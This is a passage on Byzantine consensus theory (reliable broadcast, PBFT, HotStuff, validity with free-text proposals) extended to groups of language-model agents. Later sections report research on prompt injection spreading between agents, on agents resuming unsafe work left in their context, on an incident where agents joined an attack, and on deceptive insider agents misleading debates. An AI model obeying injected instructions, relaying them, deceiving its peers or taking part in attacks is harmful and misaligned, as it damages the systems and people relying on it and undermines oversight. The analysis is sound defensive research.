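Honest agents never send ready messages for different values. The first honest agent to send "ready v" must have received echoes of v from more than (n + f)/2 agents, because f + 1 ready messages for v would have to include one from an honest agent that had already sent it. The same is true for w if any honest agent sends "ready w". Two sets of more than (n + f)/2 agents share more than f members, so at least one honest agent would have echoed both v and w, which the protocol doesn't allow.

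The smaller threshold of f + 1 ready messages ensures that if one honest agent outputs v, every honest agent eventually does. That agent has received 2f + 1 ready messages, at least f + 1 of them from honest agents, who sent the same message to everyone. Every honest agent therefore eventually receives f + 1 ready messages and sends its own. This produces at least n − f ≥ 2f + 1 ready messages, enough for every honest agent to output v.

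Suppose there are four agents, A, B, C and D, and the sender, D, is faulty. An agent sends "ready" after receiving three matching echoes or two matching ready messages, and outputs a value after receiving three matching ready messages. D sends "attack" to A and B and "retreat" to C, and each of them echoes what it received. If D does nothing more, "attack" has two echoes and "retreat" has one, so no agent sends "ready" or outputs a value.

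D might instead send A a third echo of "attack". A then sends "ready attack". If D also sends "ready attack" to B, B has two ready messages and sends its own. C now has ready messages from A and B, so it sends one too, although D told it to retreat. All three honest agents eventually hold three ready messages for "attack" and output it. D can choose whether the broadcast succeeds, but can't make it succeed for only some of the honest agents.

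The protocol needs no signatures because an agent relies on how many agents have told it the same thing directly, never on a single report of what someone else said. With ten agents, it uses at most 9 + 90 + 90 = 189 messages, compared with 3,609 for the oral-message algorithm, although only the oral-message algorithm guarantees an output when the sender is faulty.

Bracha and Toueg proved that reliable broadcast is impossible with 3f agents. Their proof uses a partition argument like the one for consensus, with the sender in the faulty group. Signatures do not help, for the same reason as in consensus.

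Reliable broadcast alone does not provide consensus. If each agent broadcasts its input, the broadcasts of faulty agents may never finish, so an honest agent can wait for only n − f broadcasts. Honest agents may then have different lists of inputs, and a majority vote on these lists can give different results.

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT, applies these ideas to a service that runs on n = 3f + 1 computers (replicas). Clients send requests, and all honest replicas must execute the same requests in the same order. Message delays can never make honest replicas disagree on this order, but they can stop progress. The Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem implies that guaranteeing progress requires some timing assumption, and PBFT uses a weak one, that delays do not keep growing faster than the replicas' time-outs.

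The replicas work in numbered *views*. In each view, one replica is the primary, which proposes the order of requests, and the others are backups. The role passes from one replica to the next as the view number increases. A request normally goes through these steps:

1. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request a sequence number. It sends the backups a signed message with the view number, the sequence number and a digest, a short fingerprint that identifies the request.
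2. **Prepare.** A backup accepts this message if it is in the same view and has not accepted a different request with that sequence number. It then sends a matching "prepare" message to all replicas. A replica is *prepared* when it has the request, the pre-prepare message and 2f matching prepare messages from different backups.
3. **Commit.** A prepared replica sends "commit" to all the others. When it has 2f + 1 matching commit messages, including its own, it executes the request, provided that it has already executed all requests with lower numbers.
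4. **Reply.** The replicas send their results to the client, which accepts a result when f + 1 replicas have reported it. At least one of them is honest.

A prepared replica holds a certificate made up of signed statements for the same request from 2f + 1 replicas, the primary and 2f backups. Any two sets of 2f + 1 replicas share at least f + 1 members, at least one of which is honest, so two different requests cannot both get certificates for the same number in the same view.

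A replica that holds a certificate cannot yet execute the request, because it may be the only one that holds it. If its messages are slow, the others might change to a new view and give the request's number to a different request. The commit step prevents this by making each replica wait for 2f + 1 commit messages, which guarantee that at least f + 1 honest replicas hold certificates.

If a backup has waited too long to execute a request, it stops accepting ordinary messages and asks for a *view change* in a signed message that includes its certificates. The next primary needs such messages from 2f + 1 replicas, including itself. It then proposes the certified requests again under their old numbers and fills any gaps with requests that do nothing. If there are several certificates for one number, it uses the one from the latest view. It also sends the messages it collected, so the backups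 can check that it has left nothing out.

A view change requires the participation of 2f + 1 replicas, and f + 1 honest replicas hold certificates for an executed request. These two sets must share at least one replica, because without overlap they would have 3f + 2 members and there are only 3f + 1 replicas. Any shared replica is honest, so it passes the certificate on to the new primary.

Suppose there are four replicas, numbered 0 to 3, and replica 0, the primary, is faulty. It assigns number 7 to request x in its messages to replicas 1 and 2, but to request y in its message to replica 3. Replicas 1 and 2 become prepared for x, because each has a certificate made up of the primary's message and two prepare messages. Replica 3 has only its own prepare message for y, so it does not become prepared. Replica 0 then sends a commit message for x to replica 1 alone. Replica 1 now has three commit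 messages and executes x, while replicas 2 and 3 wait until their timers expire. The new primary must receive messages from three of the four replicas. At least one of these is replica 1 or 2, which holds the certificate for x, so x keeps number 7.

Faulty backups cannot stop the service by repeatedly requesting view changes, because a view change happens only if at least f + 1 replicas request it. An honest replica that sees f + 1 requests adds its own, even if its timer is still running. The replicas double their time-out after each unsuccessful view change, so it eventually exceeds the real delays. At most f primaries in a row can be faulty.

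Castro and Liskov used signatures only for view changes and message authentication codes for all other messages. A receiver cannot pass these codes on as proof, but computing one took about 10 microseconds on their hardware, compared with 43 milliseconds for a signature. In their tests, a file system using PBFT was only 3% slower than an ordinary one without replicas. The prototype did not yet implement view changes, so this figure applies to normal operation with a working primary.

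The replicas must also be deterministic, so that the same request in the same state always gives the same result. If the result depends on a value such as a clock reading, the primary can propose that value along with the request. A faulty primary might propose the same wrong value to everyone, so the replicas need a fixed rule for checking it. Alternatively, the primary can collect signed values from 2f + 1 replicas, and all replicas take the median. At most f of these values come from faulty replicas, so the median lies within the range of the honest replicas' values.

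### HotStuff

In PBFT, all replicas send their votes to one another, so each decision takes on the order of n² messages. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) still requires 3f + 1 replicas but reduces the number of messages to the order of n. Replicas send their votes only to the leader, which combines n − f of them into one certificate and sends it to everyone. *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022) explains that HotStuff does this with threshold signatures, which combine many agents' signatures into a single short one. HotStuff also changes its leader for every decision, so replacing a leader must take little communication. An extra voting phase makes this possible by ensuring that at least f + 1 honest replicas hold a certificate for a proposal before any honest replica locks it. A new leader will therefore learn of the proposal from any n − f replicas and can forward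 one certificate instead of a collection of messages. The leader can continue as soon as it has n − f votes, without waiting for the maximum delay. The extra phase makes each decision take longer, but HotStuff works on four proposals at once, with each message serving a different phase of each proposal (*Bottlenecks in Blockchain Consensus Protocols*, 2021). In a test with more than 100 replicas, Yin and colleagues measured a speed comparable to that of BFT-SMaRt, an established system whose communication grows with n³ when a leader fails.

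### The minimum number of agents

The table lists the smallest group that can tolerate f Byzantine faults, for f ≥ 1. These sizes apply when every pair of agents has a direct link and no agent has trusted hardware. In synchronous networks, "broadcast" means the full task, in which honest agents always output a value. In the other two models, it means reliable broadcast, because the full task is impossible there.

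| Timing | Messages | Task | Least n | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Authenticated channels | Broadcast | 3f + 1 | Pease and colleagues |
| Synchronous | Authenticated channels | Consensus | 3f + 1 | Pease and colleagues; Fischer, Lynch and Merritt |
| Synchronous | Signatures | Broadcast | No minimum | Pease and colleagues; Lamport and colleagues |
| Synchronous | Signatures | Consensus | 2f + 1 | Lower limit: the argument about two halves with opposite inputs. Protocol: Dolev and Strong's broadcast, then a majority vote |
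| Partially synchronous | Authenticated channels | Broadcast | 3f + 1 | Bracha and Toueg |
| Partially synchronous | Authenticated channels | Consensus | 3f + 1 | *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* |
| Partially synchronous | Signatures | Broadcast | 3f + 1 | Bracha and Toueg, whose partition argument also covers signatures |
| Partially synchronous | Signatures | Consensus | 3f + 1 | *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* |
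| Asynchronous | Authenticated channels | Broadcast | 3f + 1 | Bracha and Toueg |
| Asynchronous | Authenticated channels | Consensus | 3f + 1 if randomised; impossible if deterministic | Bracha and Toueg; Fischer, Lynch and Paterson |
| Asynchronous | Signatures | Broadcast | 3f + 1 | Bracha and Toueg; Clement and colleagues |
| Asynchronous | Signatures | Consensus | 3f + 1 if randomised; impossible if deterministic | Bracha and Toueg; Fischer, Lynch and Paterson |

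## What can be guaranteed about the agreed value when proposals are free text

Lamport and colleagues required that a few traitors be unable to impose a "bad plan", but they never defined the term because they found this condition "hard to formalize". With a majority vote between two options, they could avoid the question. A few traitors can change the result of such a vote only when the loyal generals are almost equally divided, and in that case neither option counts as bad.

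This reasoning fails when agents write their answers in free text. Honest agents rarely write identical answers, so each answer may get only one vote. A faulty agent's answer then has as much support as any other.

### Versions of validity

The usual form of validity, the *unanimity rule*, requires the group to decide a value if all honest agents propose it, but two texts count as the same value only if they match character for character. Suppose four agents must decide when to restart a server. A proposes "Friday at 18:00", B proposes "6 pm on Friday", C proposes "Friday, 6 p.m.", and D, which is faulty, proposes "now". The honest agents mean the same time, but their strings differ, so the rule does not apply and the group may decide "now".

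The rule even allows a value that nobody proposed, as Georgiou, Piduguralla and Peri (2025) point out in *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory*. Tseng and Vaidya describe a protocol that can produce such a value because it runs a separate yes-or-no consensus for each bit. Suppose three honest agents propose the letters c, e and f. Their ASCII codes differ only in the last three bits, which are 011, 101 and 110. Each position has two 1s and one 0, so the group may settle on 111, which gives the letter g.

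Other protocols fall back on a default. In the phase-king method for longer values, the agents can agree on a proposal only if one of them counts at least n − f copies of it. Four agents with one fault would need three identical texts, so in the server example they would always agree on the default.

Researchers have defined several versions of validity. The table shows what each one guarantees when four agents, one of them faulty, propose four different texts.

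| Version | Requirement | With four different texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak validity | If no agent is faulty and all propose v, the group decides v | Any decision is allowed |
| Unanimity rule | If all honest agents propose v, the group decides v | Any decision is allowed |
| Strong validity | The group decides a value that some honest agent proposed | No protocol can guarantee it |
| Convex-hull validity | The decision lies within the range of the honest agents' proposals | Applies only if the agents turn the texts into numbers |
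| External validity | The decision passes a fixed test | Any text that passes is allowed |

Names for these validity properties vary between papers. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) uses "Strong Validity" for the unanimity rule and "Correct-Proposal Validity" for the property labelled strong validity in the table.

### Strong validity and the number of possible values

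With only two possible values, the unanimity rule and strong validity are equivalent, as *Near-Optimal Self-Stabilising Counting and Firing Squads* (2016) notes. If no honest agent proposed "attack", then all of them proposed "retreat", and the unanimity rule requires the group to decide "retreat". The two conditions differ only when there are three or more options.

*Distributed Consensus Revisited* (Neiger, 1993) shows that the number of honest agents needed for strong validity depends on the number of possible values. Suppose there are m possible values and n is at most mf. The agents can then be split among the values so that at most f propose each one. If they all follow the protocol, they decide some value v. But at most f agents proposed v, so all of them might be faulty agents that made up their input and otherwise followed the protocol. The other agents would receive the same messages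 and still decide v, although no honest agent had proposed it. Strong validity therefore requires n > mf. Signatures do not change this, just as they do not change the honest-majority requirement for consensus.

In a synchronous network with reliable broadcast, mf + 1 agents are enough. Each agent broadcasts its proposal, so all honest agents hold the same list of n values. They choose the most frequent value and use a fixed rule to break ties. The list has at least mf + 1 entries but only m possible values, so the most frequent value appears at least f + 1 times, and at least one of those copies comes from an honest agent. Without signatures, reliable broadcast requires 3f + 1 agents, so the minimum is the larger of 3f + 1 and mf + 1.

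In a partially synchronous network, an agent can wait for only n − f proposals, so the same counting argument must hold for those n − f. This raises the minimum number of agents to (m + 1)f + 1.

| Possible values | Synchronous, with signatures | Synchronous, without signatures | Partially synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 12 |

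*Smallest group that can guarantee strong validity with one faulty agent.*

Four agents in a synchronous network can therefore handle three options. Suppose A proposes "attack", B "retreat" and C "wait". If D, the faulty agent, broadcasts one of these options, that option has two votes and the others have one each. For example, the group retreats if D says "retreat". D can choose which honest agent's proposal wins, but it cannot make the group adopt a plan that no honest agent proposed.

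Now suppose the agents may write anything. They are asked what to do about a failing server. A proposes "restart it", B proposes "restore the backup", C proposes "call the supplier" and D proposes "erase the disk". All four agents hold this list, in which each text appears once. The list would look the same whichever agent was faulty, so the author of any text a rule selects could be the faulty one. No rule can therefore guarantee strong validity.

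Adding agents is not a practical solution. If the answer could be any string of five lower-case letters, there would be 26⁵ possible values, and tolerating one fault would take 11,881,377 agents. If the text can be any length, no number of agents is enough.

These minimums cover the worst case. In a particular run, f + 1 agents may propose the same text, and then at least one honest agent proposed it. A group can therefore decide only in such runs and otherwise report that it has no answer. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine- and Intrusion-tolerant Consensus* (2021) describes a requirement of this kind, which it credits to Mostéfaoui and Raynal and to Correia, Neves and Veríssimo. The group must never decide a value that only faulty agents proposed, and it returns an error symbol when it cannot decide. A group can meet this requirement with fewer than n/3 faulty agents, however many possible values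 there are. But four agents that word everything differently will always get the error symbol.

Strong validity also allows a decision that most honest agents opposed. Suppose seven agents, two of them faulty, must choose between "attack" and "retreat". Three honest agents propose "attack" and two propose "retreat". If both faulty agents vote for "retreat", it wins by four votes to three. *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003) defines *δ-differential consensus*, which limits this effect by requiring that no other value have more than δ more honest supporters than the chosen one. Choosing the most frequent value from a common list achieves this with δ = f, because the faulty agents can add at most f votes to the winner. This guarantee does not help with free text. If every honest agent writes a different text, no text has more than one honest supporter,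 so even a text with none is within the permitted difference.

### Averaging the meanings

The agents could also settle on something between their answers. If they propose numbers and all hold the same list of proposals, they can take the median, which lies within the range of the honest agents' numbers when a majority of the agents are honest. For texts, they could compute *embeddings*. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. An embedding with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space.

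The range of several points in d dimensions is their *convex hull*, the smallest region that contains the points and the line segment between any two points in the region. For example, the hull of three points in a plane is a triangle. In *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, Vaidya and Garg (2013) studied how many agents are needed to agree on a point in the hull of the honest agents' proposals.

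Taking the median of each coordinate separately can give a result outside the hull of the honest agents' proposals. In an example from Vaidya and Garg, three honest agents assign probabilities to three outcomes and propose (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). If a faulty fourth agent proposes (0, 0, 0), the median of every coordinate is 1/6. Each coordinate of the result, (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), lies within the honest agents' range, but the coordinates add up to 1/2 instead of 1, so the result is not a set of probabilities and lies outside the hull.

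Vaidya and Garg proved that in a synchronous network, agreement on a point in the hull is possible if and only if n is at least the larger of 3f + 1 and (d + 1)f + 1. To see why three agents are too few in a plane with one fault, suppose their proposals form a triangle. Any of the three might be faulty, so the decision has to lie in the hull of every pair. These hulls are the triangle's sides, which have no point in common. Similarly, d + 1 agents are too few in d dimensions with one fault. For larger f, each of d + 1 agents can simulate f agents, as in the proof for 3f agents, which shows that (d + 1)f agents are too few.

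To show that (d + 1)f + 1 agents are enough, Vaidya and Garg used Tverberg's theorem that any (d + 1)f + 1 points can be divided into f + 1 groups whose hulls all share at least one point. The f faulty agents can belong to at most f of these groups, so at least one group is entirely honest, and the shared point lies in its hull. The agents broadcast their proposals and use the same fixed procedure to select a point that would be valid whichever f agents were faulty.

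For an embedding with 768 numbers, agreement requires at least 770 agents to tolerate one fault and 1,539 to tolerate two. With one fault, the linear program that Vaidya and Garg use to find the point would have 592,898 variables. In an asynchronous network, where honest agents can only be required to end up close together, the minimum for one fault is 771 agents.

Four agents are far too few for this. Their embeddings usually form the corners of a tetrahedron, and leaving out one agent at a time gives its four faces, which have no common point. *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus* (2016) studies a weaker goal, where the decision may lie up to a distance δ outside the honest agents' hull. The four agents could then choose the point inside the tetrahedron that is equally far from all four faces. But a distance between embeddings has no fixed meaning, so it is hard to say which δ would be safe.

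Even 770 agents would agree only on a point, and they would still need a rule for turning it into a text. Being in the hull also guarantees less for texts than for probabilities. Vaidya and Garg note that in many optimisation problems, the acceptable solutions form a convex set, so a point between acceptable proposals is also acceptable. This is not known to hold for answers in natural language. If one agent proposes passing an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the point between their proposals may represent driving into it.

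The method is more practical when agents give a few numerical ratings instead of an embedding. Tolerating one faulty agent requires four agents in total if each gives two ratings, and five if each gives three.

### Which conditions are achievable

Civit and colleagues determined which validity conditions a deterministic protocol can meet in a partially synchronous network. They treat a validity condition as a rule that lists the allowed decisions for every possible combination of which agents are honest and what those agents proposed.

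With 3f agents or fewer, the only achievable validity conditions are trivial ones, which some fixed value satisfies in every case, so the agents could output that value without communicating. The proof extends the earlier partition argument. Suppose n − f agents decide v while the other f are silent. Another set of n − f agents can include all f silent agents and share at most f members with the first set. If the second set decided something else, the shared members could be faulty and cause both decisions in the same run. The second set must therefore also decide v, whatever its members propose. Relaxing validity thus gives no useful way around the 3f + 1 bound in this type of network.

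With at least 3f + 1 agents, a condition is achievable if and only if it meets the *similarity condition* of Civit and colleagues. Two cases are similar if at least one honest agent appears in both and every such agent makes the same proposal in both. An agent that has heard from n − f agents, counting itself, cannot tell which of the similar cases it is in. The similarity condition therefore requires a decision that is allowed in all the similar cases and that the agents can compute.

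The unanimity rule meets this condition. It can require a value v only if at least n − 2f of the n − f proposals are v, since at most f of them come from faulty agents. When n > 3f, two different values cannot both appear that many times, so the rule never requires two different values at once.

Strong validity can't be guaranteed when proposals are free text. Suppose four agents must tolerate one fault, and an agent has three different proposals, x from A, y from B and z from C. If A is faulty and D is honest but slow, the honest proposals are y, z and D's, so choosing x could violate strong validity. The same reasoning rules out y and z. No other text is safe either, because D may not have proposed it.

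Civit and colleagues also gave a protocol, Universal, that works for every achievable condition. The agents first agree on a list of n − f proposals and then all apply the same rule to it. With public keys, this takes on the order of n² messages. They proved that every non-trivial condition requires on the order of f² messages, so choosing a weaker condition does not greatly reduce the number of messages. Their framework does not cover external validity, and the extension they offer for it is incomplete.

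*All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) gives a corresponding test for synchronous networks, the containment condition. It also shows that agreement in these networks still requires on the order of f² messages, even under weak validity with two values, where a protocol may always decide 1 except when all agents are honest and all propose 0.

### Menus, standard forms and outside tests

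A designer who wants a stronger guarantee for free text has to restrict the answers or check them.

One option is to have the agents choose from a fixed menu of m answers. The counting bound then applies, so four agents in a synchronous network can guarantee strong validity for a menu of three. But someone has to write the menu before the agents see the problem, and the best answer may not be on it.

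The agents could instead build the menu themselves by broadcasting their proposals and then voting on the list. If all n proposals differ, the menu has n items, and strong validity for a single vote would require n > nf, which is impossible. The agents can avoid this by holding a separate yes-or-no vote on each text. With only two possible votes, the unanimity rule guarantees that if the result is "yes", at least one honest agent voted "yes". This works with 3f + 1 agents, but a faulty agent may still have written the text. The group also needs a fixed rule for choosing when several texts pass, and a default if none does.

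A second remedy is to convert equivalent texts to one standard, or canonical, form before comparing them. In the server example, a program could turn all three honest proposals into "Friday 18:00". The unanimity rule would then apply, and D could not change the result. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) include such a conversion in their model of AI agents that vote on changes to computer systems. They assume that the conversion is deterministic and gives equivalent outcomes the same form. They add that this assumption depends on the application and must be justified for each system.

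The conversion can give equivalent texts different forms, which splits the honest vote. Suppose four agents need three matching votes, and the faulty one stays silent. If the program fails to recognise "6 p.m." in C's proposal, only two matching votes remain and the group cannot decide. He and Yu therefore count such failures as lost support, which threatens liveness. The conversion can also give texts with different meanings the same form. A program that reduced both "restart the server" and "restart all servers" to "restart" would make agents appear to agree when they did not. All agents also need to run the same version of the program, or the same text may get different forms.

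A narrow format makes both errors less likely. A date and time in one time zone or a command with named fields is easy to standardise. An argument for a policy is harder to standardise, because two versions may differ in a qualification that only some readers think matters.

External validity instead requires agents to accept a proposal only if it passes a fixed test. Blockchains use this method. According to Civit and colleagues, blockchain tests typically check that a value follows the rules of the system, for example that nobody spends the same money twice. For a group of language-model agents, the test might run a program against a set of examples or check a mathematical proof with software. The number of possible texts no longer matters, because an honest agent can check a proposal without knowing who wrote it.

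A faulty agent's proposal can still win if it passes the validity test. A program that gives the right output for every example may contain a hidden back door, and external validity allows the group to choose it even if every honest agent proposed a safe program. The test must therefore cover everything that matters about the answer. It must also give every honest agent the same result, so a test that depends on a current price must use a recorded price that all agents share. If the test is too lenient, agents may be able to pass it without solving the problem, for example by submitting an empty answer.

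A program can check that a decision has enough valid signatures and that they all refer to the same proposal. He and Yu distinguish this kind of check from *semantic validity*, which means that a proposed change is acceptable in its context. Semantic validity may be too resource-intensive or too vaguely defined for a program to test. If language models judge it instead, they may make mistakes that the protocol cannot detect.

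### Agreement on a text and on its meaning

Even if all agents hold the same text, they may act on it differently. Suppose they agree on the instruction "The two configuration files are identical, so delete the duplicate." If agent A takes "the duplicate" to mean the older file and agent B takes it to mean the newer one, they will delete both files, even though the protocol satisfied agreement.

An ambiguous sentence is like the marginal signal in Lamport and colleagues, which some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1. Every agent receives the same words, but they come away with different instructions. Processors can resolve the difference by running a Byzantine protocol on the bits they read, because a 0 means the same to all of them. But agents that explain their readings in free text may misread the explanations too, so they need to state their readings in a form with a fixed meaning,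 such as the full path of the file to be deleted.

A shared transcript prevents a faulty agent from sending different texts to different agents, but the agent can still post a deliberately ambiguous sentence that they will read differently. Its signature on that sentence does not prove that it is faulty, because a careless honest agent could have written the same thing.

The voting scheme in He and Yu includes a partial safeguard. Each agent signs both a digest of the proposed change and the category of outcome it believes the change belongs to. A certificate is valid only if enough agents endorse the same digest and report the same category. If the categories identify the file to be deleted, A and B would report different ones, and their votes could not count toward the same certificate. This would prevent a deletion based on votes that relied on different readings, but the group might not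 reach a decision. The safeguard works only if the categories are fine enough to distinguish the readings and the agents act on the reading they reported.

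## Messages that change the agent that reads them

The classical theorems treat an honest agent as a fixed program that determines what the agent sends next from its input and the messages received so far. A message can give the program false information but cannot change its rules. If a traitor in the oral-message algorithm sends a lieutenant the text "stop relaying orders", the lieutenant's program records the text as an order and relays it like any other. The number of faulty agents therefore doesn't depend on what they write.

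A language model receives its instructions, the rules of the protocol and the other agents' messages as one sequence of text. Nothing forces it to treat one part as rules and another as data. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that copy themselves between agents, describes an agent that cannot tell its owner's instructions from the text of any other participant. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) discusses two partial remedies: putting instructions and data in separate channels, and training the model to prioritize instructions from privileged sources. Both reduce the confusion, but neither directly addresses hostile text that an agent saves to a file and later loads automatically.

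### Belief, persuasion and obedience

Suppose four agents vote on whether to erase an old disk, and D is a traitor. D's messages could affect A in three ways.

D might claim that last night's backup succeeded when it failed. If A believes this and votes "erase", its vote is wrong because of a bad input. A is still honest in the theorem's sense, because it sends the same vote to everyone and counts votes as the protocol prescribes.

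D might instead argue that nobody will ever need the data, and A might change its mind. Whether this makes A faulty depends on the protocol. If A changes its mind before the protocol starts, it is an honest agent with a different input. In a debate, agents are supposed to reconsider after reading one another's arguments, so A is still following the rules. But in the phase-king algorithm, an agent may change its value only when the vote counts or the king's message require it. If A switches because D convinced it, A has violated the protocol and counts as one of the f faulty agents.

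Finally, D's message might instruct A to vote "erase" in every round and to repeat the instruction to others. If A obeys, it is faulty and becomes a new source of the instruction. In each case, whether A is faulty depends on whether the protocol permits its later messages, not on which technique D used.

A debate can fail even if no reader becomes faulty. Suppose A, B and C all start with the right answer and D argues them out of it. All three followed the rules of the debate, yet the group violated the unanimity rule. A debate that allows this is not a Byzantine consensus protocol, however many agents take part.

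### When conversions exceed the fault limit

A message *converts* an agent if it causes the agent to stop following the protocol. Suppose ten agents run a protocol that tolerates three faults. One is a traitor, and its message converts each of the nine readers independently with probability 0.1. The guarantee is lost if at least three readers convert, because four agents are then faulty. The probability of this is

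1 − 0.9⁹ − 9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁸ − 36 × 0.1² × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.053,

or about 5.3% in a single round. The risk rises steeply with the probability of conversion. It is 0.8% if each reader converts with probability 0.05, 26% at 0.2 and 54% at 0.3. Independence matters too. If all nine readers run the same model and react identically, they convert together or not at all, and the risk at 0.1 is 10%.

Agreement takes several rounds, and the traitor can try again in each. The table shows what happens if every exposure has an independent 10% chance of converting the agent and converted agents never recover. In the last column, converted agents also send the message to everyone in later rounds.

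| Rounds completed | More than three faulty, only the traitor sends the message | More than three faulty, converted agents relay it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| 3 | 45.8% | 71.5% |
| 4 | 64.8% | 87.8% |

A deterministic protocol that tolerates three faults needs at least four rounds, so a group that meets the 3f + 1 bound would probably have more than three faulty agents before it decided.

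Adding agents helps only in the first round. In a group of 100 that tolerates 33 faults, the traitor's first message converts about ten readers, well below the limit. If the traitor and those ten readers all send the message in the next round, each remaining agent receives about 11 copies and converts with probability 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. On average, more than 70 agents are then faulty.

### Instructions that spread between agents

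*Prompt Infection* and other work in 2024 showed that malicious instructions can pass from one language model to another. More recent experiments measure how often this happens. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (*Mind Viruses*, 2026) studied texts that lead an agent to adopt a goal and pass it on. They used an automated search to find texts that spread well, so their rates describe optimised attacks rather than ordinary conversation.

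In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief to spread by direct message. They counted another agent as infected only if it clearly advocated the belief in its own memory file at the end. A text promoting AI dominance over humans spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. Infection rates were low when the first agent could reach the group only through one intermediary.

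In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an instruction could survive only in their files. The texts contained instructions to take a specific action, sometimes a destructive one, and to pass the text on. The first agent infected its partner in 61% of meetings. Agents infected later did so in 55% of meetings if they had saved the text in the file that loads as part of their instructions, and in 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. About 88% had used the instruction file, so agents infected later succeeded in roughly half of their meetings overall. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that a text with probability p of spreading at each meeting tends to spread exponentially once each carrier meets more than 1/p agents, which is about two at these rates.

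The rates depended heavily on the model and the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task to do often forgot to pass the text on. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions stopped infection almost completely, even when the researchers searched for texts that would overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded their infected partners to delete the text. On a simulated social network, the same search found no text that spread well, and the researchers found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for agents. A designer can therefore make conversion much rarer, but the theorem requires a limit on the number of faulty agents, and a low rate in tests does not guarantee one.

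Agents may also continue harmful work that they would not have started. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 20 scenarios in which an agent could carry out a prohibited action. On normal tasks, the agents did so in 0–5% of cases. The researchers then placed a record of another agent's half-finished unsafe work in the context and told the agent to continue. The rate rose to 40–95%, 5–45 percentage points higher than when they asked for the same harmful action directly. Such a record is a stronger intervention than an ordinary message because it appears as the agent's own earlier work. The experiment covers only the step from record to reader and does not show the behavior spreading through a chain of agents.

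Wu and colleagues designed the test after an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They note that the reports do not establish how the agents found the board or why they joined in.

### One deceptive agent in a group

A traitor can also ruin a group's answer without converting any other agent. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a system of seven language models on difficult reading-comprehension questions. Two layers of three models each wrote explanations, and a seventh model chose the answer without seeing the passage. When all six explainers were truthful, the system answered 92.8% of questions correctly, compared with 37.9% for the final model alone. One deceptive model in the second layer reduced the system's accuracy to 44.3%.

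Some of the deceptive models in other tests, called "promoters", had the same instructions as the truthful models, but the researchers had given them a wrong answer to support. In the theorem's terms, they were honest agents with false inputs. Accuracy fell as their number rose, though they did less damage than "opposers", which also argued against the correct answer. The models date from 2024, and the final model decided alone, so the system had no vote in which other models could outweigh a liar.

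Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, tested a group of exactly 3f + 1 agents. Three ordinary agents and one hostile insider debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The researchers trained the insider on a model of how the others would react to its arguments. Without an attack, the ordinary agents' final answers were correct 68.9% of the time. The trained insider reduced this to 25.4%, while an untrained insider reduced it only to 61.0%. Ju and colleagues took the majority of the three ordinary agents' answers only, so the insider could affect the result only through persuasion.

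Three defences that filter or weigh incoming messages raised accuracy under attack to between 32.3% and 46.1%. Training the ordinary agents to keep the answers they would have given without the insider raised it to 68.8% and also protected them against a different persuasion attack. However, the researchers did not retrain the insider against these agents, so the result does not show how well they would resist an attacker that adapts.

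### Models in which faults move

Distributed-computing theory already has models in which the set of faulty agents changes. In *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) considered an attacker who controls a limited fraction of the machines in each round but can choose different ones each time, and so can corrupt every machine over a long run. When the attacker leaves a machine, the machine restarts with a clean copy of its program from read-only memory. They showed that such a network can still store data and compute securely if the fraction is small enough.

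Later researchers asked how many agents Byzantine agreement requires under these conditions. Their models differ in when faults move and in what an agent does just after a fault leaves it (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2016, *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*). Such an agent is called *cured*. It runs the correct program again, but its stored data may still be corrupt. Juan Garay introduced one model in 1994, Buhrman and colleagues another in 1995, and Sasaki and colleagues a third. *Tight Bound on Mobile Byzantine Agreement* (Bonnet, Défago and colleagues, 2014) introduced a fourth.

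| Model | When faults move | Cured agent | Least n | With f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhrman and colleagues | With the messages | Knows it was corrupted | 3f + 1 | 10 |
| Garay | Between rounds | Knows it was corrupted and stays silent for a round | 4f + 1 | 13 |
| Bonnet and colleagues | Between rounds | Does not know, and may send everyone the same wrong message | 5f + 1 | 16 |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Between rounds | Does not know, and acts as a Byzantine agent for one more round | 6f + 1 | 19 |

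*Here f is the largest number of agents that are faulty at the same time.*

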